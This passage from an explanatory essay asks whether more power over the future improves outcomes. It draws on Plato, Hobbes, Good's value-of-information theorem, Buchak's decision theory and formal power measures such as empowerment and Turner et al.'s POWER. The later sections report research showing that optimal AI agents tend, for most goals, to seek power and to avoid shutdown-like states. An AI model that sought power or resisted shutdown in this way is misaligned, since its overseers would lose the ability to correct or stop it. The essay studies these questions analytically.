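# Does more power over the future make outcomes better?

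## What power over the future is, and how it differs from value

Power over the future is an agent's capacity to make some things happen and prevent others. The agent may be a person, a company, a state, a machine or humanity as a whole. Most agents want more of this capacity, and most assume that things would go better if they had it. Philosophers have doubted this assumption since antiquity, and more recently decision theorists, economists and writers on humanity's long-term prospects have worked on versions of the same problem. Power differs from value because it concerns what an agent could do, while the value of an outcome depends on what actually happens, which the agent's power alone does not determine.

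Thomas Hobbes, in Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". He counted strength, eloquence, riches, friends and reputation as power, and observed that many of these are also means of acquiring more, so power tends to grow. The good only has to be apparent, so riches are power even when their owner uses them to get something that looks good to him but isn't.

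Political theorists often use "power" more narrowly, to mean the power of some people over others. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) contrasts the view that all social power comes down to power over others with the view that the core notion is the power to effect outcomes. The second, broader notion is more useful for a question about the future, because a hermit who learns to grow wheat gains some power over the future without gaining power over anyone else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives an example involving several people. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and they are so deferential that they would all go along with whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend can bring about any order, so each has complete power over the outcome without having taken power from the others. Tarsney adds that power probably becomes at least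 partly rivalrous once people want different things and will not give way.

### Reach and choice

Tarsney's framework also defines power precisely. It represents the agent's situation as a branching tree in which every path ends in an outcome. At some forks the agent chooses the branch, and at others a chance event determines it with known probabilities. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each fork where it has a choice. Together, a strategy and a tree determine a probability for each possible outcome, and decision theorists call this distribution a lottery. On this account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

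An agent's *reach* is the set of futures, or probability distributions over futures, that it could bring about. Its *option set* is the smaller set of alternatives open to it at one point of choice. A chess player making the first move has an option set of twenty legal moves, while her reach includes every final position she could steer the game toward, with probabilities that depend on her opponent's play.

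The *chooser* is whoever selects from the option set, using the aims and beliefs they have when they choose. This need not be the person who built up the options. For example, an heir may decide how to spend money that someone else saved. The *evaluator's standard* is the measure of value by which somebody judges the outcome. It may be the chooser's own measure or a quite different one.

When the outcome is uncertain, the evaluator can judge a lottery by its *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of the possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. An even gamble between a future worth 9 and a future worth −20 has an expected value of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5.5.

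None of this makes power good by definition, and that is deliberate. Tarsney quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's warning that some definitions make the usefulness of power a tautology. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then having more of it is useful to you by definition.

The same trap appears in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates argues with Polus, a young admirer of the orator Gorgias. Polus says that orators have the most power in their cities because, like despots, they can kill, rob or banish anyone they please. Socrates asks whether by power he means something good for the person who has it, and Polus says of course. In that case, Socrates replies, orators and despots have the least power of anyone in the city. He argues that they do whatever they think best but without intelligence, and Polus admits that acting this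 way does a person no good.

The conclusion follows from what Polus has conceded, but most readers will feel that he shouldn't have conceded it. A despot who can banish anyone he likes plainly has something, even if it does him nothing but harm, and we can call it reach. He has enormous reach, which may or may not be good for him.

*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) argues that every conception of power carries moral and political judgements, including those that social scientists offer as purely analytic. Lukes and Haglund are criticising an account of power among social groups, which they say quietly closes off political questions. Part of their argument also applies to power over the future, because somebody has to decide which differences between futures count. A field's owner can bring about two futures if they are listed as "ploughed" and "unploughed", but millions if they are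 listed by the position of every furrow. Once people have agreed on a list, though, whether an agent could bring about a given item on it is a factual question, which they can settle even if they disagree completely about which items are good.

### Three questions about power

People who ask whether more power makes things better may want to know whether it helps the agent by the agent's own standards, whether it helps by some independent standard, or whether it is good to have regardless of what the agent does with it.

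To judge by an agent's own lights is to judge by its ends. Plato has Socrates point out that a patient who swallows unpleasant medicine wants health, not the medicine, and that merchants who face the dangers of a voyage want the money. But agents can be wrong about how to reach their ends. An agent might have all the power it needed to carry out its decision, and do exactly that, yet still fail by its own lights because the act did not serve its end.

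An agent also has more than one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but denies that this would lead him to rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Whether power helps an agent by its own standards therefore depends on all of its goals, including those that some ways of getting power would undermine.

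More power can be better by an agent's own standard without being better by an independent one. Thorstad, writing about artificial agents, notes that an agent could seek a better position for achieving its goals whether those goals were to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. By the agent's own standard, the better position helps in each case. An outsider who cares about humanity has reason to welcome it if the goal is to benefit humanity, but may be indifferent if the goal is to drink green tea.

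Power might be worth having even if it is never used. Suppose someone is glad to be free to emigrate but never does, and lives just as they would have with the border closed. If the freedom improved anything, the benefit came from having it. Many people think a choice can be worth having for its own sake. Hannah Arendt went further and treated power itself as an end in itself, sharply distinct from force and violence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*. Jürgen Habermas objected that this excludes strategic understandings of power. His objection suggests that Arendt's "power" is not quite the same as power over the future, which is entirely strategic, so her view leaves open whether more power over the future is an end in itself.

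### Four futures

A small example shows how much the answers can differ. A landowner has a valley with a village in it, and she can leave the land bare or plant it with trees. The evaluator judges the outcome by the welfare of everyone who lives there, now or later. By that standard, the bare valley is worth 3 and the planted valley is worth 5. As things stand, she will plant the trees.

Then she inherits enough money to build a dam, which adds two futures to her option set. A low dam would supply the district with clean water, a future worth 9. A high dam would generate more electricity for her to sell but flood the village, a future worth −20.

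If she chooses by the evaluator's standard, she builds the low dam and the outcome rises from 5 to 9. If she still prefers planting to either dam, the outcome stays at 5. If she prefers the high dam, the outcome falls to −20.

Her reach grew equally in all three cases, by the same two futures. The best future she could bring about went from 5 to 9 and the worst from 3 to −20, whatever she wanted. The value of an outcome depends on the option set *and* on the choice that someone makes from it, and the inheritance changed only the option set. In symbols, let *A* be the old options, *B* the new ones, *c*(*A*) the option that the chooser picks from *A*, and *V* the value of an option by the evaluator's standard. The extra power then changes the outcome by

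*V*(*c*(*A* ∪ *B*)) − *V*(*c*(*A*)).

A complete description of the agent's reach gives you *A* and *B* but not *c*, and without *c* you cannot even tell whether the difference is positive or negative.

The landowner with the high dam has done well by her own standard. Suppose she values the planted valley at 4 and the high dam at 10. Then the inheritance was worth 6 to her and −25 by the evaluator's standard. These figures don't conflict, because they measure value by different standards. Before the inheritance, all three landowners would have planted trees, and a neighbour watching them could not have told them apart. Good choices from a small set of options are therefore fairly weak evidence of what the same person would choose from a larger one.

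Adding bad options lowers the expected value of the outcome if the landowner chooses at random. The average value of her first two futures is 4, and the average of all four is −0.75, so a random chooser would do better on average not to inherit. But people with aims do not choose at random. Thorstad imagines a man who can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Adding the options of blackmail, at −150, and murder, at −500, gives him three possible crimes instead of one but hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime. That seems right for a man whose values are known and settled. The example is less reassuring when nobody knows what the chooser values, and Thorstad accepts that one needs assumptions about how an agent learns and trains before one can say much about how it will behave.

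Suppose now that the low dam might burst and drown the village, an outcome again worth −20, and that it holds with probability *p*. Instead of a certain 9, the dam then has an expected value of 9*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 29*p* − 20. This exceeds the 5 that the landowner could get from planting trees only if *p* is greater than 25/29, about 86 per cent. At 80 per cent the expected value is 3.2, so a landowner who fully shares the evaluator's standard should plant trees instead. Her choice therefore depends on how likely she thinks the dam is to hold, as well as on what she wants for the valley.

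Good outcomes can also arrive without any power. If the district council was going to build the low dam anyway, a penniless landowner would have got the future worth 9. The political theorist Brian Barry, whose account Lukes and Haglund report, defined *luck* as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* as the increase in that probability if you do try. If the landowner wants the reservoir and has a 70 per cent chance of getting it if she stays at home and a 90 per cent chance if she campaigns, her luck is 0.7 and her decisiveness 0.2. For Barry, an actor is more powerful the more opposition it could overcome. So if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that doesn't make it more powerful.

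The distinction is useful, but "without trying" is an unreliable test. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, described capitalists in capitalist democracies as systematically lucky, since they tend to get the policies they want without having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that elected governments depend on how business behaves, so owners of capital constrain politicians just by going about their ordinary affairs. Their view seems stronger. If a government drops a tax because firms would otherwise leave, the firms have affected the outcome, however little effort they made. Finding an agent's reach means working out what would follow from each thing it might do, including nothing, regardless of how hard it tries.

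### Who has asked the question

Plato and Hobbes were concerned mainly with rulers and subjects, and later political philosophers have continued to ask who holds power over whom. Some have also asked whether having more alternatives makes a person freer. Decision theorists study whether a single agent with given aims could ever have a reason to turn down an option. Economists have tried to estimate the value of being able to decide later.

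A newer group of writers came to the subject through artificial intelligence. Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They and others have built formal measures of it, and Tarsney and Thorstad are both responding to that work. Longtermists, who hold, in Thorstad's summary, that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, ask about the power of humanity as a whole. Our descendants might be able to bring about far more futures than we can, and it matters a great deal whether that is a reason to expect a good future.

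## Why a free extra option cannot harm an ideal chooser

The best argument that more power makes outcomes better is that someone who always takes the best option open to her cannot do worse when she gets another one, because she can still take whatever she would have taken before. This is a theorem, but only for a *free option*, which she can gain, hold or ignore without losing anything, and only under several other assumptions that are easy to overlook.

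### The proof for sets of options

As in the example of the landowner, let *A* be the old options and *B* the new ones. Suppose that both sets are finite, and let *a* be the option the chooser values most in *A*. After the addition, she chooses the option she values most in the combined set *A* ∪ *B*. Since that set still contains *a*, she values her new choice at least as much as *a*.

The gain is the larger of 0 and *u*(*b*) − *u*(*a*). She gains only if she values some new option more than every option she already had, in which case she will choose it. For the landowner who shares the evaluator's standard, the low dam adds 4 and the high dam adds nothing, since she would never build it. A second, equally good site for a low dam would also add nothing. The number of new options is therefore a poor estimate of their value, because options she would never take add nothing, however many there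 are.

An infinite set of options may have no best member for an ideal chooser to take. If a donor promises you any sum you name below £10, you could always have named slightly more. Adding options still cannot lower the upper limit on what you might get.

When outcomes are uncertain, *u* becomes *expected utility*, the average of the chooser's own valuations of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney uses this version of the result, in which adding lotteries to a set cannot reduce the highest expected utility in it. He points out that a chooser may therefore accept some loss or danger to reach the larger set. The landowner would give up anything worth less than 4 for the chance to build the low dam.

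### Information as a larger set of strategies

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Frank Ramsey had already reached this idea in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to another forerunner, a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Return to the case in which the low dam has an 80 per cent chance of holding, so that the landowner does better to plant trees and get 5. Now a surveyor offers to examine the ground free of charge. If the dam would hold, he has a 90 per cent chance of reporting that the ground is sound, and if it would burst, he has a 90 per cent chance of reporting that the ground is unsound. The chance that he reports sound ground is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Given that report, the dam has about a 97 per cent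 chance of holding, so she builds it. If he reports unsound ground, she plants trees. With the survey, her expected value is

0.72 × 9 + 0.02 × (−20) + 0.26 × 5 = 7.38.

The survey can still mislead her. In 2 cases out of 100, the surveyor wrongly reports sound ground and she builds a dam that bursts. Without the survey, she would have planted trees. The theorem guarantees only that the gains in other cases make up for this on average. If the surveyor were much less accurate, say right only 60 per cent of the time, the dam would have an 85.7 per cent chance of holding after a favourable report, slightly below the 86.2 per cent at which building becomes worthwhile. The survey would then be worth nothing, because she would plant trees whatever he reported.

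*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* sets out the general proof before arguing against it. The proof compares two quantities. Let *e* be an answer the chooser might get, P(*e*) its probability, and EU(*a* | *e*) the expected utility of act *a* given that answer.

- If she decides now, she gets the maximum over *a* of Σ P(*e*) · EU(*a* | *e*).
- If she learns first, she gets Σ P(*e*) · (the maximum over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*)).

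In the first case she must pick one act to cover every answer. In the second she can pick the best act for each answer, which is at least as good, given that answer, as the single act she would have picked to cover them all. So the second quantity is at least as large as the first, and strictly larger if she might get an answer that would make her prefer a different act.

Tarsney connects this with sets of options. A strategy can have the landowner act differently depending on what she learns, so the surveyor gives her four strategies instead of two.

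| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build the dam whatever the report | 3.2 |
| Plant trees whatever the report | 5 |
| Build if the report is "sound", plant if "unsound" | 7.38 |
| Plant if the report is "sound", build if "unsound" | 0.82 |

The first two rows are her old options, which she still has because she can ignore the report. Good's theorem is therefore almost a special case of the proof about *A* and *B*, but it needs one more step. The table shows that the landowner's best strategy has improved, but not that she will carry it out once the report arrives. If she maximises expected utility, she will, because each possible report contributes separately to her total expected utility, so the act that the best strategy assigns to a report is also the act she will think best when she receives it.

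### What the proofs assume

Between them, the two proofs need seven assumptions:

- The option is free. A right to build that carries a yearly fee can leave its holder poorer if she never uses it.
- The later chooser shares the present chooser's aims. A man who is giving up smoking may do better with no cigarettes in the house.
- Nobody else reacts. A neighbour who hears that the landowner could build a dam might sue her before she has decided anything.
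- The chooser judges the options correctly. She might wrongly believe that the high dam would spare the village.
- Value attaches to outcomes and not to the menu, so an option is worth the same whatever else is on offer.
- The chooser maximises expected utility. The first proof can do without this if she knows exactly what each option leads to, but Good's proof can't.
- The evaluator's standard is the chooser's own. This fails for the landowner who prefers the high dam.

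The assumption that nobody reacts must also rule out reactions made in advance. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a psychologist who works out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about their contents, and puts a dollar in that one. Someone else then gives you a note that is supposed to name the box with the dollar. You think the note is 90 per cent likely to be right. If you read it, you will follow it and have a 90 per cent chance of getting the dollar, whereas you are sure to get the dollar if you leave the note unread. The note is free, but you do better not to read it, because the psychologist put the dollar in the box you would choose without it.

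The assumptions about menus and about expected utility can fail even for a clear-headed person who acts alone and never changes her aims.

### When the menu changes the option

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a guest choosing from a bowl of fruit. She takes an apple when two are left, but she would leave that same apple if it were the last one, because taking it would be rude. No fixed ranking of the three alternatives (nothing, this apple, that apple) can produce both choices, but there is nothing wrong with her reasoning.

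The extra apple helps her here. But the proof assumed that each option has a fixed value *u*. If an option's value depends on what else is on the menu, adding an option can also do harm. Suppose a couple's wedding list runs from £10 to £20, and a guest picks a £20 present, which looks generous. Then the couple add a £200 item. The £20 present now looks rather mean, and the guest can no longer afford to look generous. The new item leaves her worse off, even though she was never going to buy it.

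Defenders of the theorem can reply that these descriptions of the options are incomplete. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different options, as are "giving the most expensive present on the list" and "giving one of the cheaper ones". Under the fuller descriptions, the new menu doesn't contain every option on the old one, so the theorem is still true but doesn't apply. Sen himself, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), separates the "culmination outcome", what the person ends up with, from the "comprehensive outcome", which includes how the choice came about.

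The reply works, but it needs a limit. If every change to a menu changed every option on it, nobody would ever gain a free option and the theorem would never apply. A sensible limit is to redescribe an option only when the chooser cares about the difference. The guest cares about leaving the bowl empty. The landowner presumably doesn't mind whether her trees grow in a valley that could have held a dam, so planting trees remains the same option after she inherits.

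In another of Sen's examples, which looks similar, the extra option probably does no harm. Someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but she goes home when he offers her a choice between tea and cocaine. She misses an afternoon she expected to enjoy, but she has learned something about him that was already true before the offer. If tea with him was always going to be worse than she imagined, she has avoided a mistake.

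Information can also change an option, as the second apple does. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and who can first read a summary that names the novel's villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her unspoiled and 3 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6. If she reads the summary, she will choose the biography and get 6 instead of 10. She can't get the 10 back by ignoring what she learned, because she would be reading a novel whose villain she already knows.

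### When a chooser may refuse free information

Many people do not maximise expected utility, and some philosophers think this is not irrational. The usual evidence comes from a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses a version in which you hold one of a hundred numbered tickets, each equally likely to come up, and choose between lotteries that pay as follows.

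| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected payoff | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| L2 | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,090 | 990.1 |
| L3 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $110 | 12.1 |
| L4 | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | $200 | 20 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 is safe, but prefer L4 to L3. No expected utility maximiser can have both preferences, however she values money. Within each pair, the two lotteries pay the same on tickets 12–100, so those tickets should not affect her choice. On the other eleven tickets, L1 pays the same as L3, and L2 pays the same as L4, so if she prefers L1 to L2, she should also prefer L3 to L4.

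The last column of the table follows the philosopher Lara Buchak's decision theory, which permits both preferences. Her rule starts from the worst outcome of a lottery and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a weight. For an expected utility maximiser, the weight is the probability *x* of getting at least that improvement. Buchak allows other functions of *x*, such as *x*², which gives the worst outcome more influence. L2 has a worst outcome of 0, a 99 per cent chance of at least $1,000, and a 10 per cent chance of $1,000 more. If utility equals money, its risk-weighted value is 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1.

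Suppose someone who follows this rule is about to choose L1 over L2, and a friend offers to tell her whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. If it is, L2 gives her ten chances in eleven of $2,000, which she values at about 1,653, so she will switch to L2. Accepting the offer therefore gives her the same payoff as choosing L2. But before she hears the answer, she values L2 at 990.1 and L1 at 1,000, so she should ask her friend not to tell her, and she would pay up to $9.90 to avoid finding out.

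*Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (Buchak 2010) attributes such refusals to the risk of misleading evidence. The friend's news would lead her to take L2, and if she turned out to hold ticket 1, she would get nothing instead of $1,000. The landowner ran the same kind of risk with her surveyor. For an expected utility maximiser, the possible gains always outweigh that risk, but they may not for someone who cares more about the worst case.

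This also happens outside Buchak's theory, as Peter Wakker's *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988) had already shown. Wakker considers someone who violates the *independence condition*, which says that if you prefer one lottery to another, you should also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, when the alternative in both cases is the same third lottery. She prefers lottery Y to lottery X, but prefers a one-in-six chance of X to a one-in-six chance of Y, with lottery Z as the alternative each time. A die settles whether she gets Z. If she learns how the die fell before she chooses, she knows that she will take Y whenever she has a choice, so learning amounts to accepting the mixture of Y and Z. If she stays ignorant, she can have the mixture of X and Z, which she prefers, so she turns the information down.

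Given a few other standard conditions, satisfying independence is equivalent to maximising expected utility, so only expected utility maximisers are certain never to refuse free information. But violating independence doesn't make someone averse to information in general. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, observes that Wakker's case uses a single die for both mixtures. If each mixture had its own die, the same person might be glad to hear how the dice had fallen.

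Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), found other choosers who might pay to avoid free data, including even some expected utility maximisers. Good's guarantee requires that probabilities add up properly over infinitely many possibilities, and someone who thinks every whole number is equally likely to come up violates that requirement. They also found that people who use a range of probabilities for an event, because they cannot give it a single one, may refuse free data.

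Using a range of probabilities instead of a single one can make free information harmful. You can bet on a fair coin, winning 3 on heads and losing 2 on tails, so the bet has an expected value of 0.5. A sealed envelope holds a card that is either red or black, and for all you know the probability of red is anything from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen both the coin and the card offers to tell you whether they "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, your probability of heads becomes whatever the probability of red was, and if they don't, it becomes whatever the probability of black was. Either way, it could now be anything from 0 to 1. If you are cautious and judge each bet by the lowest expected value in the range, you would take the bet now but turn it down after either answer, because its lowest expected value would then be −2. You can therefore foresee that hearing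 the answer, whatever it is, will make you give up a bet you now value at 0.5.

Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe a conflict between two compelling positions: that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, and that rational people may have imprecise beliefs. They show that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories.

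### Whether refusals count against the rule

Wakker drew the opposite conclusion to Buchak's. He thought a good theory of rational choice should never tell people to refuse free information or pay to avoid it, so he offered his result as an argument for independence. Irving LaValle, commenting alongside Sobel, agreed. He found independence compelling as a standard, though he admitted he often broke it in casual choices, and he suspected that people want to break it mainly because they have described the outcomes badly.

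Bad description explains some refusals. David Kelsey, in the same set of commentaries, imagines a person who might carry a gene that will kill him at about 40. He declines a test because he doesn't want to live until then knowing that he will die, even though the result would not change what he could do. Wakker replied that if the knowledge affected neither his actions nor his utility, he should be indifferent to the test. If it would fill him with dread, the dread lowers his utility, so the information was never free. That seems right, and it applies to the crime novel too. It does not apply to the woman with the lottery ticket, who isn't afraid of any news and loses nothing just by hearing it.

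Her case is harder to dismiss, and Wakker's argument against her is weaker than it first appears. Wakker showed that someone who rejects independence, as she does, will sometimes refuse information, but she may accept that. Kelsey thought that the principle of always welcoming information should follow from something more basic, which nobody had yet identified. Wakker conceded that his defence might look circular, because he set aside every ordinary reason for refusing information by assuming that the information changed nothing else.

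Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if the caution Buchak defends is rational, then a cautious person who cares only about having accurate beliefs may also do well to avoid some evidence. They therefore reject the compromise that avoiding evidence can be sensible for someone pursuing practical goals but is always a failure for someone who wants accurate beliefs.

A better response is that the larger set still contains the woman's old strategy, but she wouldn't follow it. She could listen to her friend and take L1 whatever he told her. But once she knew that her ticket was among the first eleven, she would prefer L2, and she can foresee this. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that the problem disappears for a *resolute* chooser, who keeps to her original plan even when she would now prefer to depart from it. Such a person can always listen without loss, because she can carry on as if she hadn't.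 But resoluteness has an odd drawback, since she must take L1 when, by her own rule, L2 is better.

This makes her refusal look much like that of the man who keeps no cigarettes in the house. Her tastes and her attitude to risk stay the same throughout, and she makes no mistakes, but she expects her later self to choose something she now thinks worse, and she gives something up to prevent it. The proof about sets of options still holds, because even by her own rule, the best strategy in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one. But she gets the benefit only if she can rely on herself to follow that strategy.

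## Measuring power without knowing the goal

The proofs about free options assume we know the chooser's values. Often nobody knows them, but people still want to compare the power of two agents or two positions. Counting options doesn't work because, as the ploughed field showed, the count depends on how we list the options. Philosophers who measure freedom by counting options have the same problem. Researchers have developed better measures, which either leave goals out or consider many possible goals at once.

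### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), looked for one quantity that any organism would benefit from increasing. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money in the bank. They thought that all of these give a wider choice of things to do. They also drew on the board game Othello, where strategy improved sharply once players noticed the importance of mobility, the number of moves open to them.

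Their measure treats an agent's action as a signal and what the agent senses afterwards as the message that arrives. The *mutual information* I(*A*; *S*) is the number of bits that the later sensation *S* gives, on average, about which action *A* the agent took. This depends on how often the agent takes each action, so they use the highest figure that any mixture of actions could produce. Engineers call that figure the capacity of a channel, and here it is the agent's *empowerment*:

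empowerment = the maximum, over all probability distributions on *A*, of I(*A*; *S*).

*A* may also be a sequence of several actions, with *S* the sensation at the end of it.

If chance plays no part and the agent can produce *n* results that it can tell apart, its empowerment is log₂(*n*) bits. The landowner who could plant her valley or leave it bare had 1 bit. Her inheritance raised this to 2 bits, whether she wanted the low dam, the high dam or neither. Chance lowers empowerment. Suppose she has a switch to open or close a sluice gate, and the gate ends up in the position she selects nine times in ten. She then has about 0.53 bits. If the switch worked only half the time, she would have none. But if the gate always ended up in the opposite position, she would have a full bit again, because she could tell from its position which way she had turned the switch.

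Because results are defined by what the agent senses, two outcomes count as different only if the agent can sense the difference. Turning a page with your left or right hand gives one result if you sense only the page, and two if you also feel your hands move. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive any effect of this, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could observe it. This is a limitation for anyone interested in the future, because a man who poisons a river without ever finding out has affected it as much as one who watches the fish die.

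Empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent goes on to do. Salge, Glackin and Polani stress in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) that it concerns only the *potential* flow of information, and that the mixture of actions that achieves the maximum need not resemble the agent's behaviour. It measures how much the agent could do, but not whether any of it is valuable. Klyubin and colleagues, who invented the measure, give the example of an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. If evolution favoured empowerment, they observe, the animal would keep both its eyes and its flash, whether or not the flash was any use to it.

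*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, one control panel in a house might set a decorative display to any of 1,024 patterns, which is worth 10 bits of empowerment, while another turns the heating on or off and opens or closes the front door, which is worth 2. A householder who cares only about warmth and the door should choose the second panel, but an assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the first. The problem also appeared in simulations of random environments that excluded such mechanisms. These compared empowerment with a measure of how well people could attain their goals and with a third quantity that lies between the two. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half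 the time.

### Averaging over goals

The obvious remedy is to bring goals back in, and to use many of them because nobody knows which one the agent has. Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, do this for an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A goal is a reward function *R*, which gives every state a number. A discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. V\*(*s*), the optimal value of state *s*, is the largest discounted total of rewards that an agent starting there could expect. POWER averages this over goals that come from a probability distribution *D*:

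POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · E[V\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot control which state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the total over all later steps into an average per step. For example, an agent that can never leave state *s* collects *R*(*s*) forever, for a total of *R*(*s*)/(1 − *γ*). Subtracting the first *R*(*s*) leaves *γR*(*s*)/(1 − *γ*), and multiplying by the fraction reduces this to *R*(*s*), so the state's POWER is its average reward.

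Now suppose the agent can step from *s* into any of *n* final states and stay there. The agent's POWER at *s* is the expected value of the best final state. Suppose each final state's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best value is below *x* only if all *n* values are, which has probability *x*ⁿ, so the expected best value is *n*/(*n* + 1). POWER is therefore 0.5 with one final state and 0.75 with three, and the hundredth final state adds about 0.0001.

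These values are for a chooser who optimises the goal that was drawn. If someone else evaluates the outcome and their values are unrelated to the chooser's, the chosen state is worth 0.5 to them on average, however many states were available. If the evaluator's values are exactly opposed, so that a state worth *x* to the chooser is worth 1 − *x* to the evaluator, every added state lowers the outcome's expected value to the evaluator.

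| Final states | Empowerment (bits) | Expected value to the chooser | To an evaluator with unrelated values | To an evaluator with opposed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.909 | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| 99 | 6.63 | 0.9900 | 0.5 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.9901 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |

Empowerment and POWER also grow at different rates. Going from 50 final states to 100 adds one bit of empowerment, just as going from one to two does, but it adds less than 0.01 to POWER. POWER seems the better description if you care about getting something good, but you may be more interested in the number of things an agent could do if you're worried about what it might do to you.

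POWER also assumes an agent that never makes a mistake, and Turner and colleagues admit that this produces odd results. Some sequence of actions would get you the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In their example, an agent has five possible final states, two of which it can reach only by choosing one particular action among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. With values drawn as before, an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings and acts at random gets 0.5 on average. One that can find the three easy states gets 0.75, and one that can find all five gets 0.83. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that averages what the agent would achieve with the best plan it actually knows. This version can rank options differently. Suppose that going right leads to the two hidden states and one easy state, while going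 left leads to the other two easy states. An ideal agent has more power after going right, but an agent that cannot find the hidden states has more after going left.

### What holds for most goals

A state's POWER depends on *D*, the distribution the goals are drawn from. If the only goal in *D* is to be switched off, then being switched off has as much POWER as any state can have. To get a result that doesn't depend on the choice of *D*, Turner and colleagues take any distribution, form every version of it by shuffling the rewards among the states, and check whether one state has more POWER than another under most of those versions.

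A small example shows how the vote works. Going left leads to one final state, *a*, while going right leads to a choice between *b* and *c*. The agent values the three states at 9, 4 and 1 in some order. There are six possible orders, and *a* is best in two of them, so right wins by four votes to two. Even without counting, we know right can't lose, because swapping the values of *a* and *b* turns any goal for which left is better into one for which right is better, and no two goals turn into the same one.

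The general theorems replace *b* and *c* with whole patterns of movement. Let *F*(*s*) be the set of all patterns that an agent starting at *s* could follow, where each pattern records how much (discounted) time it spends in every state. Say that *F*(*s*) contains a copy of *F*(*s*′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern in *F*(*s*′) into one in *F*(*s*). Then for every discount rate,

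POWER(*s*, *γ*) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(*s*′, *γ*),

where "≥ₘₒₛₜ" means that, whatever distribution we start from, at least as many of its shuffled versions put the first quantity strictly above the second as put it strictly below. In fact *F*(*s*) need only copy those patterns from *s*′ that are uniquely best for some goal, since the agent has no use for the others.

A second theorem concerns what the agent should do. Let P(*s*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* is optimal at *s*. If the patterns that follow *a* contain a copy of those that follow *a*′, and the agent cannot get into either region by any other route, then

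P(*s*, *a*) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(*s*, *a*′).

Exact copies are rare in complicated surroundings, so a third theorem has a weaker requirement. It covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, and it compares only where they could settle, not everything they might do on the way. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two regions if it contains a copy of the smaller. For most goals, they therefore avoid settling forever in any given state when others are available. In these models, being switched off is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, as is "game over" in Pac-Man. Under most ways of scoring the final positions in Pac-Man, the best strategy is to stay alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

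### Comparing sets of lotteries

Tarsney drops the rewards and discount rates and works directly with the set of lotteries that each position offers. He then asks what a "random agent" would choose, meaning an expected utility maximiser whose goals we know almost nothing about. Any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as one that shuffles the same values among them. We can't rule out any assignment in advance, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If it is indifferent between two positions, it picks one at random.

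| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the other position, and at least one more | Is more likely than not to choose it |
| Interiority | Lotteries that surround the other position's on every side | Almost certainly chooses it |
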